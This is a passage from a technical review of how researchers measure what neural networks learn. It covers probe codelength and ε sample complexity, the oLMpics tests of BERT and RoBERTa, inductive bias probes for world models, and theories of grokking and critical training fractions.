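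Whitney and colleagues call the example "concocted". Its learner uses Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations, and is built on the assumption that the rule is a parity. A neural probe could need far more data. But they found the same kind of crossing in an experiment on handwritten digits. They gave a probe one of three inputs: the internal activity of a network trained to classify photographs, the raw pixels, or an eight-number summary from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress digits and reproduce them. They measured loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

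| | Photograph network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Online codelength for 60 | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss after 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Online codelength for 31,936 | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| ε sample complexity, ε = 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.1 | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |

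The autoencoder's summary was the best input after 60 examples and the worst after 31,936. Even then, its codelength was shorter than that of the raw pixels, because codelength is a total that includes the early examples, where the summary did better.

Whitney and colleagues also ran Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task with different dataset sizes. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 of ELMo had the shortest codelength (885 nats, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 words, layer 0 had the longest (92,403 nats, against 52,649 for layer 1). The layer with the shortest codelength therefore depended on dataset size, although codelength had been stable across seeds and probe designs in Voita and Titov's experiments.

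The comparison of real and random tags at layer 0 could reverse in the same way. Some words are ambiguous, so loss on the real tags can't fall below a certain level at that layer, while loss on the random tags can keep falling as new words become rarer. With enough text, the real tags would take more bits to send than the random ones.

### Choosing ε

Once a researcher has chosen ε, the ranking no longer depends on the size of the dataset. If a curve reaches ε after 3,395 examples, collecting another 100,000 will not change that number, provided that the curve never rises again. But if the data run out before a curve reaches ε, the researcher can report only a lower bound. None of the three inputs had brought the loss down to 0.1 after 60 digits, so Whitney and colleagues report an ε sample complexity of "over 60" for each. The surplus description lengths at 60 digits are also lower bounds,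 so neither measure gives a ranking. Even with 31,936 examples, it is unclear whether the raw pixels or the autoencoder has the smaller surplus, because the table above lists one as 1,837 and the other as "over 1,705".

ε must also be achievable. No probe can get below the loss that remains when it makes the best possible use of its input, and for the noisy parity label that is 0.469 bits. If ε is 0.2, the probe pays a surplus of 0.269 bits on every label forever, and the surplus description length is infinite.

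Whitney and colleagues suggest two ways to set ε. For comparisons between research groups, they would use the held-out loss of a large model trained on the raw input with the full dataset. This guarantees that the raw input can reach the target, but it ties ε to one model and one dataset. In an application, they would choose ε to match the performance needed. If an object detector is useful at 80% accuracy and labels are expensive, the best input is the one that reaches 80% with the fewest labels.

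Claims about concepts, however, have no comparable basis for choosing ε, and different values can give opposite rankings. In the parity example, if ε is 0.5 bits, the noisy label meets the target with no training, while the raw data needs 19 independent examples. If ε is 0.2 bits, the raw data needs 20 and the noisy label never meets the target. In the digits example, the autoencoder's summary ranks first at ε = 0.75 nats, since it had reached that loss by 60 examples and the other two inputs had not, but it ranks last at ε = 0.1. When curves cross, using ε means choosing a loss instead of a dataset size, so a careful researcher would report results for several values of ε or show the whole curve.

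The researcher must also choose the probe and training procedure, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge, and the dataset sizes at which to train probes. On the part-of-speech task with ε = 0.1, they report 237,967 words for layer 1 and 474,838 for layer 2, but each figure is the first size they tried at which the loss was low enough, so layer 2 did not necessarily need twice as much data.

Meeting a target also doesn't show which rule the model used. A network could predict planetary orbits well enough to meet a very strict ε without having learned Newton's law.

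### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks in much the same form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) followed Hewitt and Liang's method, giving every distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining model internals, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy.

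Online codelength has also been used outside language. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) probed a version of Chronos, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. They gave it pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz and trained probes to tell which frequency band each wave came from. They kept updating a single probe and replayed older examples to it, instead of training a new probe for each block. This takes less compute, but the result then depends partly on one training trajectory.

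Because codelength grows with the number of labels, Pagani and colleagues report the share of bits saved relative to a uniform code:

space saving = 1 − (codelength ÷ uniform codelength).

Reporting the percentage saved relative to a uniform code makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare, but it can hide large differences. A uniform code for Voita and Titov's labels takes about 5,095 kilobits, so the saving at layer 0 is 96.6% for the real tags and 94.1% for the random ones. These percentages look almost equal, although the message for the random tags is 75% longer. A uniform code is also an easy baseline to beat when some tags are much more common than others.

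Pagani and colleagues' control replaces the true labels with uniformly random ones. If each example gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new examples better than chance. Any compression would then point to an error, such as copies of the same example in several batches. The control would not measure how much the probe can memorize, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, where a word keeps the same tag throughout and a probe can do better by memorizing it.

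Other researchers have applied codelength to fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a particular task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace ε with the loss that the model actually reaches:

excess description length = online codelength − n × (final held-out loss).

On the plot, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. It needs no target and no estimate of the best possible loss. A researcher can compute it from an ordinary training log by adding up the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it, using only the first pass through the data. But since the final loss usually depends on n, the measure again varies with dataset size, which Whitney and colleagues wanted to avoid. Donoway and colleagues also note that it depends on the training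 procedure and example order, so they advise keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons.

Suppose both learners in the addition example stop at 80% of the table. The invented network has an excess of about 14,600 bits. The lookup table has an excess of zero, because its loss on new pairs is the same at the end as at the start. Donoway and colleagues prove more generally that random labels give an expected excess of zero. But a network that could add before the first example would also have an excess near zero. A low value therefore means either that the model learned nothing that generalizes or that it had little left to learn, and the final loss shows which.

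*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the measure to test whether fine-tuning taught a language model something new or brought out an ability it already had. When the model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues caution that the measure shows only how much predictions improved, not whether the improvement came from understanding, pattern matching or memorization.

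## Separating what a pretrained model knew from what it was taught

When a pretrained language model does well after further training, we can't always tell from its final score which stage its ability came from. Suppose a model can tell which of two people is older after researchers train it on 4,000 examples. It may have learned the order of the numbers and the meaning of "older" in pretraining, so that the examples only showed it what kind of answer to give. Or it may have learned from the examples how to compare the numbers, in which case premise 3 fails.

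Researchers can test the model before any further training, when any success could only come from pretraining. A model may still fail such a test because the wording is unfamiliar, so researchers can also plot a learning curve. They assume that a model needs few examples to get used to the wording and many more to learn a skill. They can also repeat the training with a control that removes something the model is supposed to rely on.

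### The oLMpics study

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) used all of these methods on eight reasoning tasks. They tested five versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that learned by filling in words hidden from sentences. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but learned from ten times as much text. These models are long out of date, but researchers still face the problem of separating what a pretrained model knew from what it was taught.

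For six of the tasks, the researchers wrote each question as a sentence with a gap and a few permitted answers. In the age comparison task, for example, a 35-year-old speaker might describe a 21-year-old as "___ than me", and the model had to choose "younger" or "older". The model could attempt this without further training because it had filled gaps throughout pretraining. The researchers tried several phrasings for each task and kept the one with the best average score across models, which makes awkward wording a less likely reason for failure, but still a possible one.

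The researchers then trained on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and about 4,000 examples in most tasks, with several seeds. Training adjusted only the small output network that turns the model's internal activity into a choice of word. Two tasks had longer answers and needed a new output network, so a test without training would have been meaningless. For those tasks, they trained the whole model.

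The researchers used two language controls. In the no-language control, they deleted everything except the gap and the two ages, leaving "24 ___ 55", and replaced "older" and "younger" with "blah" and "ya". In the perturbed-language control, they kept the sentence but replaced key words such as "age" and "than" with nonsense words. For each control, they calculated a sensitivity score, the average drop in accuracy across training sizes, with more weight on the small ones. They also trained a baseline with no language model, only an output network that received GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers.

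| Age comparison | No training | Peak accuracy | Sensitivity to removing language | Sensitivity to nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98% | 100% | 51 | 31 |
| BERT-WWM | 70% | 100% | 15 | 13 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68% | 91% | 25 | 24 |
| BERT-large | 50% | 57% | 0 | 1 |
| BERT-base | 49% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| GloVe baseline | 49% | 79% | 0 | 0 |

RoBERTa-large and BERT-WWM (a BERT trained to fill in whole words instead of fragments) reached the same peak accuracy. But RoBERTa-large scored 98% before any further training, so its accuracy came from pretraining. BERT-WWM started at 70% and lost much less accuracy than RoBERTa-large when the language was removed. Talmor and colleagues concluded that BERT-WWM had partly learned the task from the training examples.

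The choice of ages complicates that conclusion. The training sentences used ages from 43 to 120 and the test sentences ages from 15 to 38, so no test number appeared in training. On the addition table, by contrast, the network has seen every symbol before the test. Here, the examples gave no information about whether 17 comes before 30. To get 100% on the test, BERT-WWM must have had some representation of numerical size from pretraining, and the examples probably taught it how to connect size with the two answers. A low sensitivity score is therefore ambiguous. The model may have learned the whole task from the examples, or it may have known the order of the numbers already and needed only to find out whether "blah" went with the larger one. (The GloVe vectors also come from text, which may be how the baseline reached 79%.)

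A high score without training is also ambiguous, because the model may have a narrower skill than the concept being tested. RoBERTa-large compared ages almost perfectly between 15 and 105 but failed outside that range. When the sentence gave birth years from 1920 to 2000 instead, the model was right 76% of the time, even though the larger number belongs to the younger person. When the birth-year sentence contained typical ages, so that one person was born in the year 21 and the other in the year 35, accuracy fell to 12%, far below chance. The model apparently treated the numbers as ages and ignored the words around them. It always answered "older" when the age sentence contained birth years. Pretraining had clearly supplied the skill, which satisfies premise 3, but the skill was narrower than numerical order, so premise 2 fails for that concept.

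RoBERTa-large's results on all eight tasks varied widely.

| Task and example | Chance | No training | Peak | Baseline peak | Sensitivity to removing language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages: is a 21-year-old younger than a 35-year-old? | 50% | 98% | 100% | 79% | 51 |
| Sizes: is an airplane larger than a house? | 50% | 84% | 91% | 74% | 26 |
| Negation: it was "not" or "really" hot, it was really cold | 50% | 75% | 91% | 80% | 21 |
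| Frequency: how often does a chicken have horns? | 20% | 14% | 55% | 56% | 5 |
| Shared category: what are a ferry and a floatplane? | 33% | 45% | 56% | 47% | 3 |
| Oldest of three: first, second or third? | 33% | 29% | 49% | 48% | 2 |
| Two properties: what is at hand and used for writing? | 33% | – | 87% | 49% | 4 |
| Two linked facts: when did John Lennon's band form? | 33% | – | 50% | 54% | 2 |

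The size task also separated training from test material, with animals in one and general objects in the other. RoBERTa-large did well from the start, so it had probably learned about sizes in pretraining. On the frequency task, training raised its accuracy steeply, from 14% to 55%, but the baseline rose just as much, so the gain came from the training examples and not from latent knowledge. Talmor and colleagues' closing summary lists this task among RoBERTa-large's successes, but their results contradict that. The ability to compare two ages also did not extend to picking the oldest of three.

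The two-properties task shows a limit of the language controls. RoBERTa-large finished 38 points above the baseline, but removing the language hardly reduced its performance. The stripped question still contains "hand" and "writing", so the model can still use whatever it learned about pens in pretraining. Low sensitivity here suggests that the model made little use of the question's grammar, including the word "and", but it doesn't show that pretraining was useless.

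### Varying the amount of pretraining text

Another way to isolate the contribution of pretraining is to vary the amount. Besides training probes, Zhang and colleagues tested their models' grammar without any further training. The test has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by one edit, and only one is acceptable English. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

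Most of the improvement came between 1 million and 100 million words. At 100 million, the models were within 9 percentage points of human agreement, and 300 times as much text added only 6 points. Grammatical agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, leveled off first, with nearly all the gain before 10 million words. Questions and other constructions that link distant parts of a sentence took up to 100 million. The model pretrained on 30 billion words had still not learned some contrasts involving quantifiers, such as the one between "nobody ate more than two cookies", which is acceptable, and "nobody ate at least two cookies", which is odd.

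The probe results were similar. About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the gain on syntax, while the curve for meaning was still rising slightly after 100 million. Because the other method trains nothing, this agreement makes it unlikely that the probes alone produced the early plateau.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the models further on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. On most tasks, performance improved fastest beyond 1 billion words of pretraining text, and only one showed a possible sign of leveling off by 30 billion. The models therefore needed far less text to represent most of the grammatical features than to do well on the practical tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tasks also require common sense, which takes more text to learn, or that models learn to represent features before they learn to use them.

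*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) supports the second explanation. It trained RoBERTa models on examples whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then tested which rule the models applied to new cases. The models could extract many grammatical features after little pretraining, but they began to prefer relying on them only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining data.

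These thresholds may partly reflect how long the models trained, not just how much text they had. Zhang and colleagues point out that T5, another language model, performed similarly on SuperGLUE whether it was trained on about 500 million words or 34 billion. The T5 models all trained for the same number of steps, so those with less text saw it many times, whereas Zhang and colleagues stopped training their small-data models early.

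### The inductive bias probe

When a training set is consistent with more than one rule, training a model on it reveals which rule the model prefers. Vafa and colleagues developed this idea into a general test for a *world model*, meaning a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. Their planetary and Othello networks already predicted very well. The test checked whether the networks also generalized from small, unfamiliar datasets according to the state of the solar system or the board.

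Their simplest case is a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first. Each input is a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they belong to the same state. The inductive bias probe then works as follows:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train a copy of the model on 100 inputs with their labels.
3. Record its predictions on held-out inputs.
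4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 trained copies.

There is no single correct answer for a state that is missing from the 100 examples, so accuracy would be the wrong measure. The researchers instead calculated two probabilities over the 100 copies:

respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

distinguishing states = P(different predictions, given different states).

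They rescaled both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model needs to do well on both, because one that gives every input the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between different states.

They compared each pretrained network with an untrained one of the same design. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, and a transformer is the type most language models use.

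| | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, pretrained | Distinguishing states, untrained | Distinguishing states, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Line, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The Othello transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but pretraining made it no better at respecting the state of the board and worse at distinguishing boards. It was worse at distinguishing two boards that allowed the same next moves (0.46) than two that didn't (0.63). This fits the earlier finding that when Mamba, another type of network, reconstructed boards, it often got squares wrong but still got the legal moves right.

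The Othello test also had to distinguish knowing the board from recognizing rearranged move lists. In a random sample of games, two move lists that lead to the same board are nearly always rearrangements of each other, so a model that recognized only rearrangements would seem to know the board. The researchers therefore used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders.

For planetary motion, the labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had the models predict the values at the other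 times. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the values as forces. The test used only five solar systems and one prompt design, so it is weak evidence about what such models know of physics.

### Replies in 2026

Retraining a model to test it also changes it, so a poor result could come from the retraining. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the planetary experiment and compared full retraining on forces with a linear probe on the unchanged network. Across 50 test sets outside the range of the pretraining data, the linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full retraining. A linear probe on the raw positions got 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force much easier to recover.

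They also found that retraining had weakened the network's representation of speed and of distance from the star. They attribute this to narrow data, since the star's mass was the same in every retraining example in their replication. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass in their larger force experiment and still got nonsensical formulas. The figure of 0.91 is also probably a little too high, because Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets.

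Full retraining can also make a pretrained model look better than it is. In a simulation of supernovae, the pretrained networks predicted poorly, and linear probes on them found almost nothing about internal energy (correlations of about 0.2 or less). After full retraining on that quantity, the correlation was 0.71, because the network had learned about internal energy from the retraining data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network failed to learn Newton's law and attribute the failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions they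 could use. When a network could use two positions, a linear probe recovered 99.9% of the variation in force. When it could use 100, a probe recovered about 90% of the variation in force but 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the elliptical orbit. The network with 100 positions seems to extend an ellipse, as Kepler might have done, and it predicted more accurately.

The two replies differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions. A correlation of 0.91 means that a linear probe accounts for at most 83% of the variation in force. Internò and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network had encoded the physics, while Liu and colleagues treat about 90% as a partial success by a network that mainly fits curves. Neither reply shows that the network uses the force to make its predictions, and Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their improved networks.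 Vafa and colleagues had already objected that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and that an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives a stricter reading of the unchanged Othello network. Placing a piece in Othello flips the opposing pieces it traps, but much of the board can be predicted from where the pieces were placed, without working out the flips. On a published Othello model, a linear probe for black, white or empty squares scored 74.5%, below this placement baseline. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or empty scored 98.6%, or about one wrong square per board, and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Nearly the whole board could therefore be read from that model. This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' result, since a network might contain the board and still generalize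 by legal moves.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), a small transformer learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them, without receiving their coordinates. It still formed an internal map from which a linear probe could read the coordinates. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the model on one task at a time. Training on angles allowed it to use the new cities in all the tasks, but training on distances helped only with distances. In runs on pairs of tasks, the errors in the new cities' positions on the map were nearly ten times as large when one of the tasks was distance. When the invented cities were included in pretraining, the model placed them as accurately as any others. Poor generalization after further training therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked a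 map, because further training can fail to use a map that the model has.

### A good starting point for training

A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and credit a pretrained model with a concept it lacks. The model might learn a task quickly because its parameters are easy to adjust or provide generally useful features. Comparing it with an untrained model can't show whether the speed comes from these advantages or from the concept, because the untrained model lacks both.

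Vafa and colleagues' Othello results include a likely case. They trained models to report whether black or white had more pieces on the board, and the pretrained transformer got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Yet on the inductive bias probe, pretraining had not made this transformer any more likely to generalize by the state of the board. Pretraining evidently helped in some other way, perhaps by providing partial information about the board that was good enough for a count. The two experiments used different games and training data, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

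A model can even become harder to adapt as it improves. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open language model, from different points in its pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a question-answering test.

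The copies also differed in learning rate, so Springer and colleagues repeated the experiment with small models whose learning rate always fell to zero. The same amount of random noise in the parameters did more damage after longer pretraining. Performance after further training therefore depends partly on how fragile the parameters are, as well as on what the model knows. The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion tokens.

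The same doubt applies to the SuperGLUE curves of Zhang and colleagues, since the models with more pretraining may simply have been easier to train further. Talmor and colleagues kept the internal activity fixed in six of their tasks. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the fixed activity might still be a convenient set of features for learning the task.

A better control would be a model with equally extensive pretraining that lacks only the concept. BERT-large comes fairly close in the age task. It has the same architecture as RoBERTa-large and plenty of pretraining, but its accuracy never rose above 57%, so pretraining in general was not enough. However, RoBERTa had seen ten times as much text, which may also have made it a better starting point. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that RoBERTa-large scored 98% before any further training.

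## Why accuracy can jump at a critical training fraction

A network trained from scratch can't have gained its ability from pretraining, but its learning curve can still be hard to interpret because its accuracy can jump. On arithmetic tables, raising the training fraction by only a few percentage points can take held-out accuracy from near chance to near 100%. The critical training fraction is the fraction below which a given training procedure does not reach high held-out accuracy.

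The jump may occur partly because the training data then contain enough information to reveal the rule. But the critical fraction can't depend on the rule alone, because one network learned addition modulo 113 from 12% of the table, while another needed 31%.

### Grokking and the limit on training steps

Power and colleagues were the first to describe grokking, the late rise in held-out accuracy. They used twelve tables, nine in arithmetic modulo 97 and three based on S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each cell in the main S₅ table gives the result of doing two rearrangements in order, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. They usually stopped each run after 100,000 steps and plotted the best held-out accuracy up to that point against the training fraction.

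Their best-known run used half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy showed little sign of generalization until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. To show how late generalization can start, the researchers had switched off weight decay and allowed a million steps. If they had stopped this run at their usual limit, they would have recorded a failure at a training fraction of 50%.

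Such delays were typical of training sets close to the smallest that worked. With larger sets, training and held-out accuracy rose roughly together. Power and colleagues trained networks on S₅ for up to 500,000 steps, with seven seeds per training fraction, and recorded the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy. When the training set contained between 25% and 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised this time by 40–50%. The networks still eventually reached 100% held-out accuracy, and they still fitted their training cells within 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

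If every run stops at the same step, accuracy can jump at some training fraction even though the training time needed changes gradually. Suppose a network needs 50,000 steps at a training fraction of 30%, and each percentage point removed from that fraction increases the steps needed by 45%.

| Training fraction | Steps needed | Generalizes within 100,000 steps | Generalizes within 500,000 steps |
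|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50,000 | yes | yes |
| 29% | 72,500 | yes | yes |
| 28% | 105,000 | no | yes |
| 26% | 221,000 | no | yes |
| 24% | 465,000 | no | yes |
| 23% | 674,000 | no | no |

The critical fraction is 29% with the shorter limit and 24% with the longer one, although the table and the network are the same.

More training steps won't necessarily make every run succeed. The networks failed to learn the polynomial x³ + xy² + y from 95% of the table, and it may require a different learner. But they did learn another untidy-looking rule, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, so how untidy a rule looks doesn't fully explain the failures. Rules that give the same result when x and y are swapped tended to need less data than similar rules that don't.

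The critical fraction also depends on the training procedure. On S₅, weight decay more than halved the data needed in most comparisons. Some networks trained without weight decay also generalized, but only at high training fractions.

### Formulas for the time to generalize

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the time to generalize across 384 combinations of task, network width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that did not break down, 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those runs, Kataria fitted the formula

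T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where T is the number of steps, H the width, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data therefore cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only a sixth.

Near the critical fraction, this formula gives a much gentler slope than the S₅ experiment. Cutting the training fraction from 30% to 29% would add 7% to the time, compared with the 40–50% that Power and colleagues found. The networks and tasks differed, but the choice of runs probably matters more. Kataria tested only four fractions (30%, 50%, 70% and 97%), and the formula leaves out the runs that never generalized. It therefore mostly describes networks that had plenty of data, and could miss a steep rise just above the threshold.

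The other exponents vary between studies too. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) trained small transformers and found that the delay was roughly proportional to 1/η and to 1/λ^1.26. On that estimate, halving weight decay multiplies the delay by about 2.4, while Kataria's formula gives a factor of 1.6 for the total time. A researcher can't use an exponent from one study to work out how long another network should train.

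Kataria also conjectures that networks with weight decay below about 1.0 never get past memorization, no matter how long they train. But some runs with a weight decay of 0.1 did generalize, and the others lasted only 150,000 steps, so they may just have needed more training.

### Equations that put the symbols on a line

The time limit doesn't explain why less data should slow generalization. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) derives both the slowdown and a threshold from the equations that the training examples impose on a simple network.

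The network learns ordinary addition of the numbers from 0 to p − 1. It represents each symbol i by a list of adjustable numbers, Eᵢ, which we can picture as a point in space. To answer i + j, it adds Eᵢ and Eⱼ and passes the total to a decoder, which produces the answer. The order of i and j doesn't matter, so Liu and colleagues count i + j and j + i as one example. With six symbols, there are 21 examples.

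The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly and that the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. It then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the training set includes 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. Both have the answer 4, so the decoder must give the same output for E₀ + E₄ and E₁ + E₃.
2. By the second assumption, the two inputs must be equal: E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃. This means that E₄ − E₃ = E₁ − E₀. The step from 3 to 4 has the same length and direction as the step from 0 to 1, so the four points form a parallelogram.
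3. Other training examples that share an answer give more equations. From 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3, we get E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃. From 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, we get E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁.
4. Let E₀ = a and E₁ = a + b. The last equation gives E₂ = a + 2b. The first gives E₄ = E₃ + b, and putting this into E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃ gives E₃ = a + 3b. It follows that E₄ = a + 4b and E₅ = a + 5b.

All six symbols now lie on a line at equal intervals. The network can answer a held-out example such as 2 + 2, because E₂ + E₂ equals E₀ + E₄, for which the decoder already gives 4. Seven examples were enough to fix the line. (Liu and colleagues say eight, but their list includes 2 + 4 twice.)

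A count of equations shows roughly where the threshold should be. The starting point a and the step b can take any value, so p symbols need p − 2 independent equations. Among training examples with the same answer, the first adds no equation and each later one adds one. A training set of n examples with k different answers therefore supplies at most n − k equations. For ten symbols, there are 55 possible examples and the network needs eight equations. The averages over random training sets are:

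| Training examples | Training fraction | Average n − k | Equations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20% | 2.3 | 8 |
| 16 | 29% | 4.7 | 8 |
| 22 | 40% | 8.3 | 8 |
| 28 | 51% | 12.6 | 8 |

The average passes eight at about 40%. Some equations follow from others, so a training set with 22 examples may still fall short. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set fixes the line and found that it rises sharply near 0.4. They also trained networks and counted the steps until 95% of the possible parallelograms had formed. This count changed abruptly near the same fraction. For the six rearrangements of three objects, where the order of combining them matters, the observed threshold was about 0.5.

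The same equations explain why training is slow just above the threshold. In a simplified model of training, each kind of deviation from a line shrinks over time as e^(−rt), with its own rate r. Below the threshold, at least one deviation violates none of the equations, so its rate is zero and it never shrinks. Just above the threshold, the equations rule out every deviation, but the slowest rate tends to be small. The time to form the line is proportional to 1/r for the slowest deviation, so it falls as a larger training set raises that rate.

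This is the clearest case in which a threshold reflects information in the data, but it depends on a design that simplified the task. Liu and colleagues built addition into the network, so it had to learn only where to put the symbols. Even then, most networks formed fewer parallelograms than the training data implied. When a training set for four symbols determined the line, the final arrangement still varied with the learning rates and the seed. A line doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy either, since the decoder needs at least one training example for each answer. With the ten symbols 0 to 9, only 9 + 9 makes 18, so the network can't learn that answer if the example is held out.

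The proof does not carry over directly to addition modulo 97, because 97 equal steps must lead back to the start. On a line, that is possible only if each step has length zero, which puts all the symbols at the same point. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, the symbols formed a circle around the time that held-out accuracy became perfect. This suggests a similar process, but there is no matching calculation of the threshold.

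### Competition between memorizing and generalizing

Even when a training set contains enough information to determine the rule, a network can fit the data by memorizing it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay determines which solution the network learns. They define a circuit as any mechanism inside a network that computes answers, and suppose that a network trained on the addition table can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one.

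A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Higher logits for the right answers reduce the loss, but they usually require larger parameters, which weight decay pushes towards zero. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small parameters. Training with weight decay should therefore strengthen the more efficient circuit and weaken the other.

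The memorizing circuit has to store one more answer for each new training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for the new pair, so it doesn't have to change. Memorization is therefore more efficient than generalization for very small training sets and less efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size. Above it, a network groks if it learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one.

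"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested the assumption about efficiency on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. Some networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize. These networks needed larger parameters to produce logits of a given size when the training set was larger. Networks that relied almost entirely on the generalizing circuit needed parameters of about the same size regardless of how many pairs they trained on.

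Varma and colleagues' most surprising prediction was that a network could lose the rule after learning it, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until they could add perfectly, then continued training on only a small part of it. The rule still fitted every pair in that part, but when the part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. The size at which this happened was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay. They had predicted this too, because the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

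Ungrokking is strong evidence that thresholds do not depend only on whether the training set contains enough information to infer the rule. These networks had already learned the rule before they were trained on the smaller set, and they lost it because training favored another solution that fitted the same pairs.

Varma and colleagues also expected that some networks near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and generalize only partly, which is called semi-grokking. They trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six of the 200 finished with clearly intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others plateaued temporarily. A network with 1,532 training pairs, or 12% of the table, rose to about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100%. Its training set didn't change, so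 the number of equations in it can't explain the plateau.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions of this theory. But six runs out of 200 is modest support for semi-grokking, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory did not strictly require it. The theory's larger gap is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in the long division run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that training without weight decay also tends to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly.

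They also found that the critical size depends on a network's training history. A network trained from scratch got about 70% of held-out pairs right with around 2,000 training pairs. Networks that had first learned the full table kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. They conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept".

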